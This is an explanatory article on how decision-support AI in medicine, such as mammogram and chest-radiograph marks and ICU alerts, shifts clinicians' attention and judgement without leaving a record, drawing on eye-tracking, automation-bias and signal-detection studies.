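# How decision-support AI influences clinicians without leaving a record

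## What counts as influence and what counts as a record

Decision-support AI is software that gives a clinician a mark, score, overlay, ranking or recommendation but leaves the clinician to make the decision and sign for it. Hospitals use it to point out suspicious spots on scans, guide surgeons and endoscopists during procedures, and warn of patients whose condition may be getting worse. The software can affect clinicians' decisions by changing what they notice or how they interpret what they have already noticed.

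Hospital records rarely show whether AI influenced a clinician's decision. The electronic health record (EHR), the hospital's main patient record system, keeps an audit log, which automatically lists who opened or changed what, and when. Noori, Boussina and colleagues (2025) point out in *A global log for medical AI* that these logs do not capture the use of AI models, and that there is no broadly adopted standard for recording each instance of AI use in care.

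### Three families of system

The oldest type of decision-support AI marks medical images. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates this software as a medical device, and the FDA's *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022) says it is intended to "direct attention to portions of an image" that may reveal an abnormality. Under this definition, the software's purpose is to change where the clinician looks. For example, one type of program marks mammograms for clusters of microcalcifications, tiny calcium deposits that can be an early sign of breast cancer.

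Other systems work during a procedure by drawing graphics, called an overlay, on top of a live picture. In a colonoscopy, software can put a box round a suspected polyp while the endoscopist is moving the camera. Surgical systems can outline a hidden artery over the surgeon's view.

The remaining kind of decision-support AI produces risk scores and alerts from patient data. The intensive care unit of the University Hospital of Bern runs a model called BEACON, which warns of failing circulation or breathing. Noori and colleagues logged it for 114 days and collected 223,840 records on 212 patients. A BEACON alert flags a patient who may need attention, and the physician decides whether to act.

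### Influence as a counterfactual

Influence here means the difference between what a clinician noticed or decided with the system and what the same clinician would have noticed or decided without it. This definition is counterfactual, meaning it compares what happened with what would have happened if only the AI output had been different.

Statisticians have a compact notation for this, which Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, apply to people who receive AI recommendations. D(1) is the decision with the AI output. D(0) is the same person's decision on the same case without it. For a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to report a nodule, yes counts as 1 and no as 0, and then:

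Influence = D(1) − D(0)

A result of 1 means the output led the clinician to report something they would otherwise have left out. A result of −1 means it led them to leave out something they would otherwise have reported. A result of 0 means the decision would have been the same with or without the output. An image that the software returns with no boxes on it also counts as output, because it can change a decision too.

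A clinician reads the scan either with the AI's output or without it, so only one of the two readings is observed. Asking the same person to read the scan again later does not fully solve the problem, because they may remember it. For this reason, the FDA recommends at least four weeks between sessions in studies where clinicians read the same cases more than once.

A clinician's agreement with the software's recommendation does not show that the software influenced the decision, because the clinician might have made the same decision without it. Outside medicine, Ben-Michael and colleagues analysed interim results from a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, in which a judge setting bail received a risk tool's recommendation in some hearings and not in others. The judge's decisions matched the recommendation in 69.9% of cases when it was not shown and 75.5% when it was. Showing the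 recommendation therefore raised agreement by about 5.6 percentage points (standard error 2.0), and most of the agreement would have occurred anyway.

In the same trial, the judge imposed cash bail in about 25% of cases in both groups, so the totals alone would have hidden the shifts towards and away from bail, which roughly cancelled out. The judge's rate of wrong classifications did not change either. The trial shows that average influence can be measured across many cases when chance decides who sees the output. It cannot show which hearings the judge would have decided differently, but a patient, a hospital or a court usually wants to know that about a single case.

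*Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human-AI Complementarity* (2024) classifies decision-makers by what they would do if the algorithm recommended one option, recommended the other, or sent nothing. Some ignore the advice, some follow it and some defy it. The rest make one choice when the algorithm sends nothing and the opposite choice when it sends any recommendation, like a doctor who orders a blood test whenever an alert arrives, whatever the alert advises. If a chart shows a recommendation to order a test and then an order for that test, the doctor could be any of these types except one who defies advice. If the doctor is one who ignores advice, the software had no influence on the order.

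### From output to decision

Discussions of AI in medicine often fail to distinguish four events: the system produced an output, the output was displayed, the clinician looked at it, and the output changed the decision.

An inference log is an AI system's own list of its runs, with their inputs, model version and outputs. It can include warnings that no doctor received. At the Bern hospital, BEACON's alarms clustered around admission, with 16.5% of them in a patient's first hour in the unit, when doctors are already at the bedside. The hospital then stopped passing first-hour alerts on to physicians, but BEACON could still generate them, so an inference log could still contain them.

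Displaying an output on a screen that the clinician has open counts as exposure, whether or not they look at it. Confirming that they looked requires an eye tracker, which records fixations, the brief pauses of the eye on one spot. The clinician's own account is a weak substitute. *Eye Movements in Medical Image Perception* (Wu and Wolfe, 2019) describes an experiment in which people viewed a scene for three seconds and then clicked on the 12 places where they thought they had looked. They did no better than when they guessed where somebody else would have looked. The experiment used ordinary scenes, but Wu and Wolfe suspect that radiologists have similar trouble with medical images.

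Gaze data also don't show whether a clinician noticed what they looked at. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* describes an experiment in which 24 experienced radiologists searched chest CT scans for lung nodules. The researchers had placed a picture of a gorilla, 48 times the size of an average nodule, in the last scan. Twenty of the radiologists did not report it, although eye tracking showed that 12 of them had looked straight at it. Gaze data help even less when the AI marks nothing, because the image has no box for the clinician to look at.

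A trace is any stored data from which someone could later infer exposure or influence. Most traces show only the first event or the first two. James Alan Miller, writing for TechTarget about business software, distinguishes an audit trail, which shows that an action took place, from a "decision trail", which would also preserve what the human reviewer saw and what that person accepted, rejected or edited. A hospital that kept a decision trail would know much more about exposure and about the clinician's response. But it would still have a record only of D(1), because the other decision in the comparison was never made and no log of actual events can contain it.

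### Attention and judgement

Influence can act on attention, meaning what the clinician notices, or on judgement, meaning what the clinician makes of it. Research on missed findings supports the distinction. Wu and Wolfe describe how Kundel, Nodine and Carmody tracked the eyes of clinicians who were searching chest X-rays for nodules, and sorted the misses into three types. In about 30% the eyes never landed on the nodule. In about 25% they landed briefly and moved on. In the remaining 45% the clinician looked long or repeatedly at the nodule and still did not report it, which suggests that they had seen something and judged it harmless. A box on the image might prevent a miss of the first type by drawing the eye. For the last type it would have to change the clinician's mind. (Gaze only suggests which type a miss belongs to, since nobody observed the judgement itself.)

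Inattentional blindness is the failure to notice a fully visible, unexpected object while attention is on another task. *Inattentional blindness in medicine* (Hults, Ding and colleagues, 2024) applies strict criteria, requiring that the object be entirely unexpected, that the person be able to do the main task without noticing it, and that the study measure noticing directly. The paper found 14 articles on the subject in medicine, including work on augmented reality in surgery, and concluded that most did not clearly distinguish inattentional blindness from other causes. A radiologist who stops searching after finding one lesion and misses a second has made a different kind of error, because radiologists know a second lesion may be there. The distinction makes no difference to the patient, but it affects the remedy, since training and selection may help people search for things they expect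 while doing little to help them notice the unexpected.

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated suggestion, or the absence of one, despite contrary evidence. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) divides the resulting errors into commission, where the clinician follows incorrect advice, and omission, where the clinician fails to act because no prompt appeared. The agency adds that the bias grows in urgent situations because there is less time to weigh other information. According to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, the effect is reportedly strongest when the machine advises that a case is normal. *Article 14* of the EU AI Act also names automation bias, requiring that people who oversee high-risk AI systems be able to stay aware of it.

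How much either effect matters may depend on when the output appears. Clinicians doing a concurrent reading see the AI output as soon as they open the image, while those doing a sequential reading first read the image without it and then again with it. *Impact of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Radiologist Performance*, a review of AI for finding lung nodules on CT, notes that concurrent readers cannot "unsee" the marks. It also found that sequential reading added about 78 seconds per case on average and concurrent reading saved about 11, though neither result was statistically significant.

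The order of reading also affects the record. Concurrent reading produces no unaided opinion. In routine work, sequential reading comes closest to producing both D(0) and D(1), provided that somebody saves the first opinion before the marks appear. Even then, that opinion is an imperfect match for D(0), because a radiologist who knows that the software will check the image next may read it differently from one who has no software.

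Hospitals buy these systems to influence clinicians' decisions, and the changes are often improvements. *Software using artificial intelligence for nodule and cancer detection*, a review of lung cancer screening, covered seven studies in which trained radiologists used AI while reading CT scans. With AI, they found a larger share of real abnormalities (higher sensitivity) but correctly cleared a smaller share of healthy cases (lower specificity). For nodules large enough to need action, sensitivity rose by 5% to 13% and specificity fell by 3% to 6%, so some patients had a nodule found that would otherwise have gone unreported, and some had a false alarm.

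In the prescribing experiment reported in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, correct alerts cut prescribing errors by 58.8%, while incorrect decision support raised them by 86.6%. When the software failed to give a needed alert, participants missed 28.7% more errors than people who had no decision support. This is the clearest evidence here that the absence of an alert influences people. In a hospital, this influence would also be the hardest to trace, because the chart would contain no alert to ask about.

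### An invented case

In a made-up case, a 58-year-old woman with a persistent cough has a chest radiograph. The hospital's AI software, which looks only for lung nodules, draws a box around a small nodule in her right lung. The box is already on the image when the radiologist opens it. The radiologist reports the nodule, recommends a CT scan and signs the report. On the left side there is also a small pneumothorax, a partial collapse of the lung caused by air leaking into the space around it. It is faint but visible, and the radiologist does not report it. The signed report does not mention the AI.

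This case involves two decisions, each with its own D(1) and D(0), so the same box could have helped with one finding and harmed the other. For the nodule, D(1) is 1. If the radiologist would have found it unaided, the influence was zero. If not, the influence was 1, and the software may have led to an earlier cancer diagnosis. For the collapsed lung, D(1) is 0. The radiologist might have missed it anyway, since small ones are easy to miss, and then the influence was zero. Or the box may have drawn attention to the right side and ended the search early, in which case the influence was −1.

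Missing the collapsed lung would probably not count as inattentional blindness under Hults and colleagues' criteria, because a radiologist reading a chest image is supposed to look for any abnormality. It might involve automation bias, because a hurried reader could have taken the absence of a box on the left as a sign that the left side was clear, even though the software does not look for collapsed lungs. The FDA lists the user's knowledge of what the software is designed to mark as one of the factors that can affect performance.

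An inference log, if the hospital kept one, would show that the software produced the box. The display settings would indicate that the box was very likely on the screen. The signed report would read the same whether the box caused the miss or had nothing to do with it.

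## How marks on an image change where radiologists look

A mark on a medical image can draw a radiologist's eye to a spot sooner, hold it there longer, and change how much of the rest of the image they search. Researchers study these effects by tracking radiologists' eye movements as they read the same images with and without marks. In both of the main experiments, radiologists spent more time on a lesion when AI marks were available, but the results conflict on whether they then paid more or less attention to the rest of the image.

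### How researchers measure gaze

An eye tracker shines infrared light at the eyes and uses the reflections to calculate where on the screen a person is looking. Brunyé, Drew and colleagues (2019), in *A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation*, give a tenth of a second as an example of the shortest pause that counts as a fixation. The quick eye movements between fixations are called saccades.

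Time to first fixation is the time from the start of a reading until the gaze first enters the area around the lesion. Dwell time is the total time the gaze spends in that area. In the work on missed nodules described earlier, Kundel and Nodine used 600 milliseconds within 2.8 degrees of the nodule as the threshold between a brief look and a long one.

Coverage is the share of the organ that the radiologist looks at. To calculate it, researchers must assume how far from the point of gaze the eye can see detail, expressed as a visual angle. On a screen at distance d, an angle θ spans a length of d × tan θ. At 60 cm, 2.5 degrees spans about 2.6 cm and 1.1 degrees spans about 1.2 cm.

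Two recent experiments used different methods to measure coverage, the share of the breast or lungs that a radiologist looked at. Gommers, Verboom and colleagues, in *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (July 2025), counted the parts of the breast within 2.5 degrees of a fixation and found coverage of about a tenth. Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues, in *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display* (2026), divided the lungs into a grid and counted every cell that the path of the gaze crossed, with a margin of about 1.1 degrees. Their radiologists' median coverage ranged from 47% to 86%. The studies can therefore be compared on the direction in which coverage changed, but not on the percentages.

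### Two experiments with different results

Gommers and colleagues had 12 breast screening radiologists read mammograms from 150 women, half of whom had breast cancer. The AI system gave suspicious regions a score from 1 to 100. With its support, the radiologists' area under the curve (AUC) rose from 0.93 to 0.97. The AUC is the probability that a reader rates a randomly chosen cancer case as more suspicious than a randomly chosen case without cancer. Sensitivity rose from 81.7% to 87.2% and specificity from 89.0% to 91.1%, but neither change was statistically significant.

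Matsumoto and colleagues had three radiologists read 180 chest radiographs, 120 of which showed a single nodule or mass. The researchers, rather than an AI, marked 96 of the 120 lesions with a correct box and 12 of the 60 normal images with a false one. They told the radiologists that the boxes came from an AI with 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity.

| Measure | Gommers and colleagues, mammograms | Matsumoto and colleagues, chest radiographs |
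|---|---|---|
| Time to first fixation on the lesion | 3.4 s without AI, 3.8 s with it (no detectable difference) | 1.3 s sooner with boxes |
| Time spent on the lesion | 4.4 s without AI, 5.4 s with it | 1.3 s longer with boxes |
| Coverage | 11.1% of the breast without AI, 9.5% with it | 10.5 percentage points more of the lungs with boxes |
| Reading time | 29.4 s without AI, 30.8 s with it (no detectable difference) | 4.9 s longer with boxes |

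The timing of the marks probably explains the difference in first fixations. The boxes on the chest radiographs were visible from the start, as in any concurrent reading, while the marks on the mammograms appeared only when the radiologist clicked a button. Hall (2025), in *Mammography Study*, quotes Gommers and colleagues' suggestion that readers first searched as usual and turned to the marked regions after clicking. By then, many would already have looked at the lesion. *Sharper Screening AI Boosts Radiologist Accuracy and Focus*, a trade summary of the experiment, adds that radiologists tended to cover more of the breast before turning on the marks than afterwards.

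The difference in coverage is harder to explain, partly because all three radiologists in Matsumoto and colleagues' study read the images with boxes first and without boxes at least two weeks later. If they read faster the second time, because they knew the task or had lost interest in it, the session with boxes would show longer readings and wider coverage even if the boxes had no effect. The session order is less likely to explain the earlier first fixations with boxes, since practice should have helped the radiologists find lesions sooner in the second session, but they found them later.

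The gaze analysis also covered only the 96 correctly marked lesions. After the researchers excluded readings with too much missing eye-tracking data, 247 of the 288 possible pairs remained. The results therefore describe how three people searched when the box was right, and do not show how a false box affects the search.

### When marks are wrong or missing

Matsumoto and colleagues recorded how accurately each of three radiologists read images with false or missing boxes. Of 12 normal images with false boxes, one radiologist correctly called 2 normal when the boxes were visible and 7 without them. Of 12 lesions with missing boxes, the same radiologist found 2 in the session with boxes and 8 in the session without. Practice alone does not explain the improvement well, because in the second session, which had no boxes, this radiologist did worse on the lesions that had earlier carried correct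 boxes, finding 79 of 96 rather than 95.

This radiologist's overall sensitivity hardly changed, at 79.2% without boxes and 80.8% with them, because opposite shifts roughly cancelled out, as in the bail trial. The boxes affected the other two radiologists much less. With boxes, they correctly called 11 and 10 of the 12 falsely marked images normal, whereas both got all 12 right when the boxes were absent. They also found slightly more of the unmarked lesions with boxes than without.

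Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) report a larger test of wrong marks in *Automation bias in action*. Ten readers from the NHS breast screening programme read 60 mammograms without AI and again six weeks later with a commercial AI system. The researchers deliberately included 14 cases where the AI missed the cancer and another 14 where it put false marks. On the cancers the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it.

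On the falsely marked cases, specificity rose from 21% to 39%, which is surprising if marks simply make readers more suspicious. Low scores on the marks may have reassured readers. In one normal mammogram shown in AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, the AI made three marks, scored 35, 35 and 10 out of 100. Six of the ten readers wrongly flagged something on the image without AI, but only two did with it. Gommers suggests something similar about her own experiment in the Radiological Society of North America's 2025 press release, *AI Helps Radiologists Spot More Lesions in Mammograms*. The order of the rounds is again a weakness, because sensitivity would also have fallen and specificity risen if readers had become generally less willing to recall women in the second round.

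Readers' gaze changed only slightly with AI. On the cancers that the AI missed, they made 0.44 fixations per second with AI and 0.47 without, a difference of less than one fixation over a 25-second reading. Fixation length also dropped from 0.56 to 0.54 seconds, but accounts differ on where. Taib and colleagues' conference abstract reports the drop for the falsely marked cases, while AuntMinnie's report on the later journal paper gives it for the missed cancers. An average rate cannot show whether readers looked at the cancer itself. Still, such a small change seems unlikely to account for a 32-point fall in sensitivity, so much of the effect probably lay in how readers judged what they saw.

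AI can also change a report without detectably changing the search. Khoobi, von der Stueck and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of Reporting Mode and Clinical Experience on Radiologists' Gaze*, had eight readers report on chest radiographs in free text, with an empty template, and with a template that AI had already filled in. Compared with free text, the AI template roughly halved the number of saccades over the image, from 205 to 97. The empty template, however, had already cut them to 123, and the researchers found no significant difference in gaze between the two templates. Agreement with an expert panel, corrected for chance, was 0.60 with the empty template and 0.71 with the AI template. A comparison with free text alone would have credited the AI with a change in gaze that came largely from the form. (With only eight readers, the experiment could have missed a small effect of the AI itself.)

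### What an unmarked region may signal

Radiologists who know that software usually marks lesions have some reason to treat an unmarked image as safer. In Matsumoto and colleagues' set, two thirds of the images contained a lesion, but only 12 (20%) of the 60 images with no box did.

Moher, Delos Reyes and Drew (2024), in *Cue relevance drives early quitting in visual search*, tested how marks on an image affect a search. The 163 participants, all members of the public, looked for a letter T among Ls on a background resembling breast tissue. One group searched without help. Two other groups sometimes saw a red circle around one letter. When a T was present, the circle marked it 75% of the time for one group and 25% for the other.

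Overall, the reliable circles raised the share of Ts that people found from 63% to 78%. But when a reliable circle marked the wrong letter, people found only 42% of the Ts. Unreliable circles in the wrong place did not cause this drop, and people found 62%.

Each participant completed 300 trials, and a T was present in 100 of them. In the group with reliable circles, the circle was in the wrong place in 25 of those 100 trials. Another 100 trials had a circle but no T. The circled letter was therefore an L in 125 trials, and only 25 of these, or 20%, had a T elsewhere. In the group with unreliable circles, the figure was 75 out of 175, or 43%. Stopping early after a reliable circle was therefore partly a sensible response to the odds, even though it made people miss more Ts.

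The experiment differs from a reading room in its marks as well as its participants. In both groups with circles, a screen without a circle never contained a T, whereas real software sometimes leaves a cancer unmarked. People's beliefs about the software also affect how they search. *The message matters*, a paper on computer aids in cancer search, describes earlier work in which people searched more thoroughly after researchers told them the aid was less accurate.

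Even with reliable software, the absence of a mark is informative only about the abnormalities that the software looks for.

### Satisfaction of search

Satisfaction of search is the tendency to miss a second abnormality after finding a first. The name comes from the idea that the radiologist becomes satisfied and stops looking. A mark could make this worse by leading the radiologist to a finding early, or reduce it by leaving more time for the rest of the image.

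In *Does Computer-Aided Diagnosis for Lung Tumors Change Satisfaction of Search*, Berbaum, Caldwell and colleagues (2007) used marks that were never wrong to test for satisfaction of search, the tendency to miss other abnormalities after finding one. Sixteen observers read 57 chest radiographs twice, once with an artificial nodule added and once without. Half of the radiographs also showed real abnormalities of other kinds. Whenever the nodule was present, a mark pointed to it. The AUC for the other abnormalities was 0.68 without the nodule and 0.65 with it, so satisfaction of search still occurred. The effect did not differ significantly in size from that in an earlier experiment without marks.

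This result complicates the invented case of the woman with a cough. Suppose finding the nodule on the right led the radiologist to miss the collapsed lung on the left. If the radiologist found the nodule only because of the box, then the box also led to the miss and so harmed the patient. Otherwise, the radiologist would probably have missed the collapsed lung even without the box.

Researchers also disagree about whether people stop looking. Brunyé and colleagues describe work in which finding one lung nodule did not impair the detection of others but did change how willing observers were to report them. Berbaum and colleagues likewise found that observers used a stricter threshold for reporting when marks were present, though the result was just short of statistical significance. They suggested that the stricter threshold might reflect less searching, but they could not confirm this because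 they measured decisions rather than gaze.

### Looking without noticing

In the gorilla experiment, published as *The Invisible Gorilla Strikes Again*, Trafton Drew and colleagues showed that radiologists can look straight at something without noticing it. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *The (Really Scary) Invisible Gorilla*, those who missed the gorilla had scrolled past it more than four times on average, and all of them saw it when shown the image again. A coverage measure would have counted that part of the lung as searched.

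A low number of fixations can also be misleading. According to Brunyé and colleagues, experts can often detect a cancer on a mammogram from a first overall impression, before their eyes begin to search. The region around a cancer may therefore have few fixations either because the radiologist skipped it or because a glance was enough.

The same uncertainty would remain even if hospitals routinely recorded gaze. It would be greater in colonoscopy and surgery, because the image moves and the clinician may not get a second look.

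### Efficient search or lost findings

Gommers and colleagues interpret the reduced coverage in their experiment as more efficient search. With AI, radiologists covered about 14% less of the breast, spent a second longer on lesions, and separated cancers from normal cases more accurately in about the same time. Research on experts in other fields makes this interpretation plausible. In *The invisible 800-pound gorilla*, Robson and Tangen (2023) hid a gorilla in fingerprints and found that professional analysts were more likely than novices to miss it when it was large. They attribute this to the analysts' expertise in filtering out what did not matter to the task.

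The comparison with fingerprint analysts is limited because they had learned for themselves what to ignore, and a gorilla is irrelevant to matching fingerprints. On a medical image, software built to find one type of disease may draw attention away from a region that matters for another. Hall quotes Gommers and colleagues as writing that radiologists examined the images "less comprehensively" with AI. The area they no longer covered could have contained something the AI was not designed to find.

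Even without AI, radiologists miss many findings they are not looking for. Hults and colleagues describe an experiment in which 50 radiologists searched chest CT scans for lung nodules. The last scan also contained a large breast mass, which 33 of them did not report. If AI marks narrow the search further, they could add to these misses, though only 17 of these radiologists reported the mass without marks.

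How much a narrower search matters also depends on the type of image. A screening mammogram is mainly used to look for breast cancer, so a narrower search loses relatively little if the AI is good at finding it. A chest radiograph can show disease of the heart, bones and lungs, and more of its value comes from chance findings. Matsumoto and colleagues found wider coverage on chest radiographs, which is somewhat reassuring, but they told their readers to assess only the lungs.

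Neither eye-tracking experiment measured whether radiologists missed incidental findings, because Gommers and colleagues scored the readings only for breast cancer and Matsumoto and colleagues only for a single nodule or mass. Cancer was also present in 50% of the mammograms in the experiment, compared with about 0.4% in real screening, according to an editorial by Jeremy Wolfe of Harvard Medical School, quoted by Hall. Wolfe warns that readers are more likely to miss a cancer when the disease is rarer. In laboratory searches that Brunyé and colleagues describe, detection fell from about 93% to 70% when targets appeared in 1% of images instead of 50%. Radiologists in routine screening may therefore already search less thoroughly than those in the experiment did, and marks could have a different effect on how much of each image they examine.

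## How a suggestion shifts the judgement itself

The experiment by Taib and colleagues suggests that software can change what a clinician concludes about an image without much changing how they look at it. A clinician's judgement can shift because their estimate moves towards the AI's, because they need to be more or less suspicious before reporting something, or because they stop looking for evidence against the suggestion.

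### Anchors, thresholds and contrary evidence

Anchoring is the tendency for a person's estimate to stay close to a value they have already seen. A radiologist who would have put the chance of cancer at 30% may settle on 60% after seeing the AI's estimate of 80%. A low AI score can also pull the estimate down for something the radiologist would otherwise have found worrying.

A clinician's threshold is the level of suspicion at which they call a case abnormal. Suppose a radiologist's suspicion of a case stays at 40% whatever the AI output, but using the software leads them to lower their threshold from 50% to 35%. They will then call this case abnormal, along with many others they would previously have passed as normal. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* warns that a similar shift could happen without the radiologist noticing when AI sorts mammograms by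 risk, because the high-risk list contains more cancers than an ordinary one.

Clinicians who accept a suggestion may also look less hard for evidence against it, for example by not comparing the image with an older one. *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* calls this confirmation bias, but cautions that direct evidence on such biases in breast imaging is limited. Reader experiments are poorly suited to detecting this bias because a participant who receives only one set of images has little contrary evidence to neglect.

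All these shifts can cause errors of both commission and omission. A score of 80% might persuade a radiologist to report a harmless shadow (commission), while a score of 5%, or no mark, might persuade them to dismiss a tumour (omission).

### Measuring the pull of a suggestion

Researchers who study advice often measure its effect with a ratio called the weight of advice:

Weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate)

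If a radiologist's suspicion is 30% at first, the AI gives 80%, and the radiologist ends at 60%, the weight is (60 − 30) / (80 − 30) = 0.6. A weight of 0 means the advice had no effect, and a weight of 1 means the radiologist adopted it completely. A negative weight means they moved away from it.

The advice and the estimates must be on the same scale, but AI scores do not always meet this condition. In *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, the breast radiologist Filippo Pesapane points out that a score of 87 does not mean an 87% chance of cancer.

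The ratio is also undefined when the advice equals the initial estimate, even though such advice can make a clinician more confident. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* asked radiology residents why they had changed their assessments of mammograms after seeing AI output. BI-RADS is the standard scale for grading how suspicious a breast image looks. When the residents' confidence changed but their BI-RADS category did not, the main reason they gave was that they trusted the AI more than their own first judgement.

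Concurrent reading leaves no initial estimate, so the weight cannot be calculated. Suppose the radiologist's final suspicion is 60% and the AI's score is 80%. An initial suspicion of 30% would give a weight of 0.6, but 50% would give 0.33 and 60% would give 0. The final value is also missing in the invented case of the woman with a cough, because the report describes a nodule without giving a percentage.

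Experimenters can get the initial value by asking for it. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* (2024), Nagendran, Festor and colleagues had 19 intensive care physicians treat a simulated patient with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The physicians chose doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure, saw a recommendation that they believed might help, and then confirmed or changed their doses. Their final doses of the drug differed from safe recommendations by an average of 0.04 micrograms per kilogram per minute, and from unsafe ones by 0.30. The larger difference suggests that they did not simply adopt unsafe advice, but it does not show how much weight they gave it. The researchers had made the unsafe recommendations extreme, so a physician could move a long way towards one and still end up far from it.

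### Readier to report or better at telling cases apart

A reader who finds more disease with AI may have become better at recognising it, or just more willing to call cases abnormal. Signal detection theory separates the two using the hit rate H (sensitivity) and the false-alarm rate F (the share of healthy cases the reader calls abnormal).

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 80% becomes 0.84 and 10% becomes −1.28. A higher d′ means the reader is better at separating diseased from healthy cases. A positive c means the reader is reluctant to call disease, and a negative c means they call it readily. Both formulas assume that the reader's suspicion follows a normal curve of the same width in diseased and healthy cases.

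| | Hits | False alarms | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 80% | 10% | 2.12 | 0.22 |
| With AI | 88% | 18% | 2.09 | −0.13 |

In this made-up example, the reader has become much more willing to report disease but no better at distinguishing sick patients from healthy ones. Among 1,000 patients, of whom 100 have the disease, the reader would correctly identify 8 more sick patients and wrongly report disease in 72 more healthy ones. If a study reported only the hit rate, this would look like an improvement in detection.

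Whether the change is worthwhile depends on how harmful false alarms and misses are. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) uses a model in which a clinician calls a case abnormal when the odds of disease exceed the harm of a false alarm divided by the harm of a miss. If a miss is four times as bad, the odds must exceed 1 to 4, which is a probability of 20%. A clinician who came to regard misses as worse, perhaps because the AI had marked something, would use a lower threshold even if their estimate of the probability had not changed.

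Applying the formulas to the median results of Taib and colleagues gives a rough estimate of how readers' judgement changed when the AI was wrong, either missing a cancer or falsely marking a healthy breast. In these cases, the threshold c rose from about −0.68 without AI to 0 with it, so readers became considerably less ready to call cancer. Their d′ fell from −0.25 to −0.56. Both values are negative because, even without AI, readers called these healthy breasts abnormal more often than the cancers. This calculation combines medians from two small and unusual sets of cases, so it shows only that a changed threshold could account for much of the effect.

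Both measures need many cases, and so they cannot show whether a lower threshold led to any one report.

### Experiments with wrong advice

In the most widely cited experiment on mammograms, *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists assign BI-RADS categories to 50 mammograms with the help of suggestions. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from a new AI product, but no such product existed. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong.

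That 60-point gap probably overstates the harm from wrong advice. Diagnostic Imaging notes that the researchers did not compare these results with readings done without AI. Correct suggestions may have raised accuracy above what the radiologists would have achieved alone, and the gap would then include that improvement as well as the harm from wrong advice.

A more recent experiment led by Pesapane did include unaided readings. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms, first without AI and at least a month later with it. The researchers secretly changed 30% of the AI's recommendations by one category, which made them wrong but plausible. Radiologists followed the altered recommendations in 36.1% of cases (65 of 180) when they saw them before making their own decision and in 33.9% (61 of 180) when they saw them afterwards.

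The cases where the advice appeared afterwards are stronger evidence of influence, because the radiologist gave up a correct first impression for a wrong recommendation. (The researchers call this anchoring bias, although the radiologists moved away from their own first value.) When the advice came first, some of the answers that matched the wrong advice may have been mistakes the radiologist would have made anyway. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with radiology residents, has the same weakness, because it counted any answer that matched the AI's wrong suggestion as automation bias.

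Radiologists may be as susceptible to wrong advice from a colleague as they are to wrong advice from an AI. *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology* describes an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which inaccurate advice made physicians' diagnoses less accurate, whether the researchers attributed it to an AI or to a radiologist. Part of what researchers call automation bias may therefore be a general tendency to follow advice.

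Language models give advice as written argument, which could make mistakes harder to spot. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls it plausible that fluent, assured text conveys more confidence than the output deserves, but found no study that tested this directly. The randomised trial *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, which ran from June to August 2025, tested whether such advice would mislead physicians in Pakistan. NEJM Clinician reports that 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six fictitious cases and could consult ChatGPT if they wished. One group received error-free suggestions, while the other received suggestions into which the researchers had inserted clinically significant mistakes.

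About 70% of the physicians consulted ChatGPT, and those in the group with flawed suggestions had significantly lower scores for diagnostic reasoning. The flawed suggestions affected them even though they had taken the course and were free to ignore the advice. As in the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, however, the study compared good advice with bad advice, so the difference in scores does not show how the physicians would have done without any.

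### Does experience protect?

Three of the experiments on medical images, including the two on mammography, divided their readers by experience. The third, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, had nine readers look for aneurysms, bulges in the arteries of the brain, on 20 scans. The readers assessed each scan with and without the AI, and some of the scans carried false AI marks.

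| Readers' experience | Mammograms rated correctly, with right and wrong suggestions | Altered mammogram advice followed when shown first | Falsely marked brain scans rated unremarkable, without and with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 79.7% and 19.8% | 41.7% | 63.3% and 23.3% |
| Medium | 81.3% and 24.8% | 36.7% | 60.0% and 46.7% |
| High | 82.3% and 45.5% | 30.0% | 63.3% and 63.3% |

The most experienced readers were the least affected in all three experiments, but they were completely unaffected only on the brain scans. On the mammograms, even very experienced radiologists rated fewer than half of the cases correctly when the suggestion was wrong. Nine people read the brain scans and six took part in Pesapane's experiment, so each level of experience had only two or three readers, and one unusually sceptical expert could change the result.

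In the 2023 experiment, correct suggestions nearly removed the difference between experienced and inexperienced radiologists, while wrong ones widened it to about 26 percentage points. People with less experience may therefore gain more from good software and lose more from bad software. Pesapane describes another study, published in July 2026, in which AI raised the cancer detection rate of general radiologists towards that of breast specialists.

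In a larger experiment, Agarwal and colleagues studied 227 radiologists. They cite a later analysis of their data in which neither experience nor accuracy without AI reliably predicted who would benefit from it. They also cite work in which radiologists with a better sense of their own accuracy gained more. Knowing when to doubt oneself may be a different skill from reading images well, and years of practice do not guarantee it.

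### Too little use of correct advice

Clinicians also reject advice that would have helped them. Five radiology societies, in *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, call this algorithmic aversion and list it alongside automation bias as a risk.

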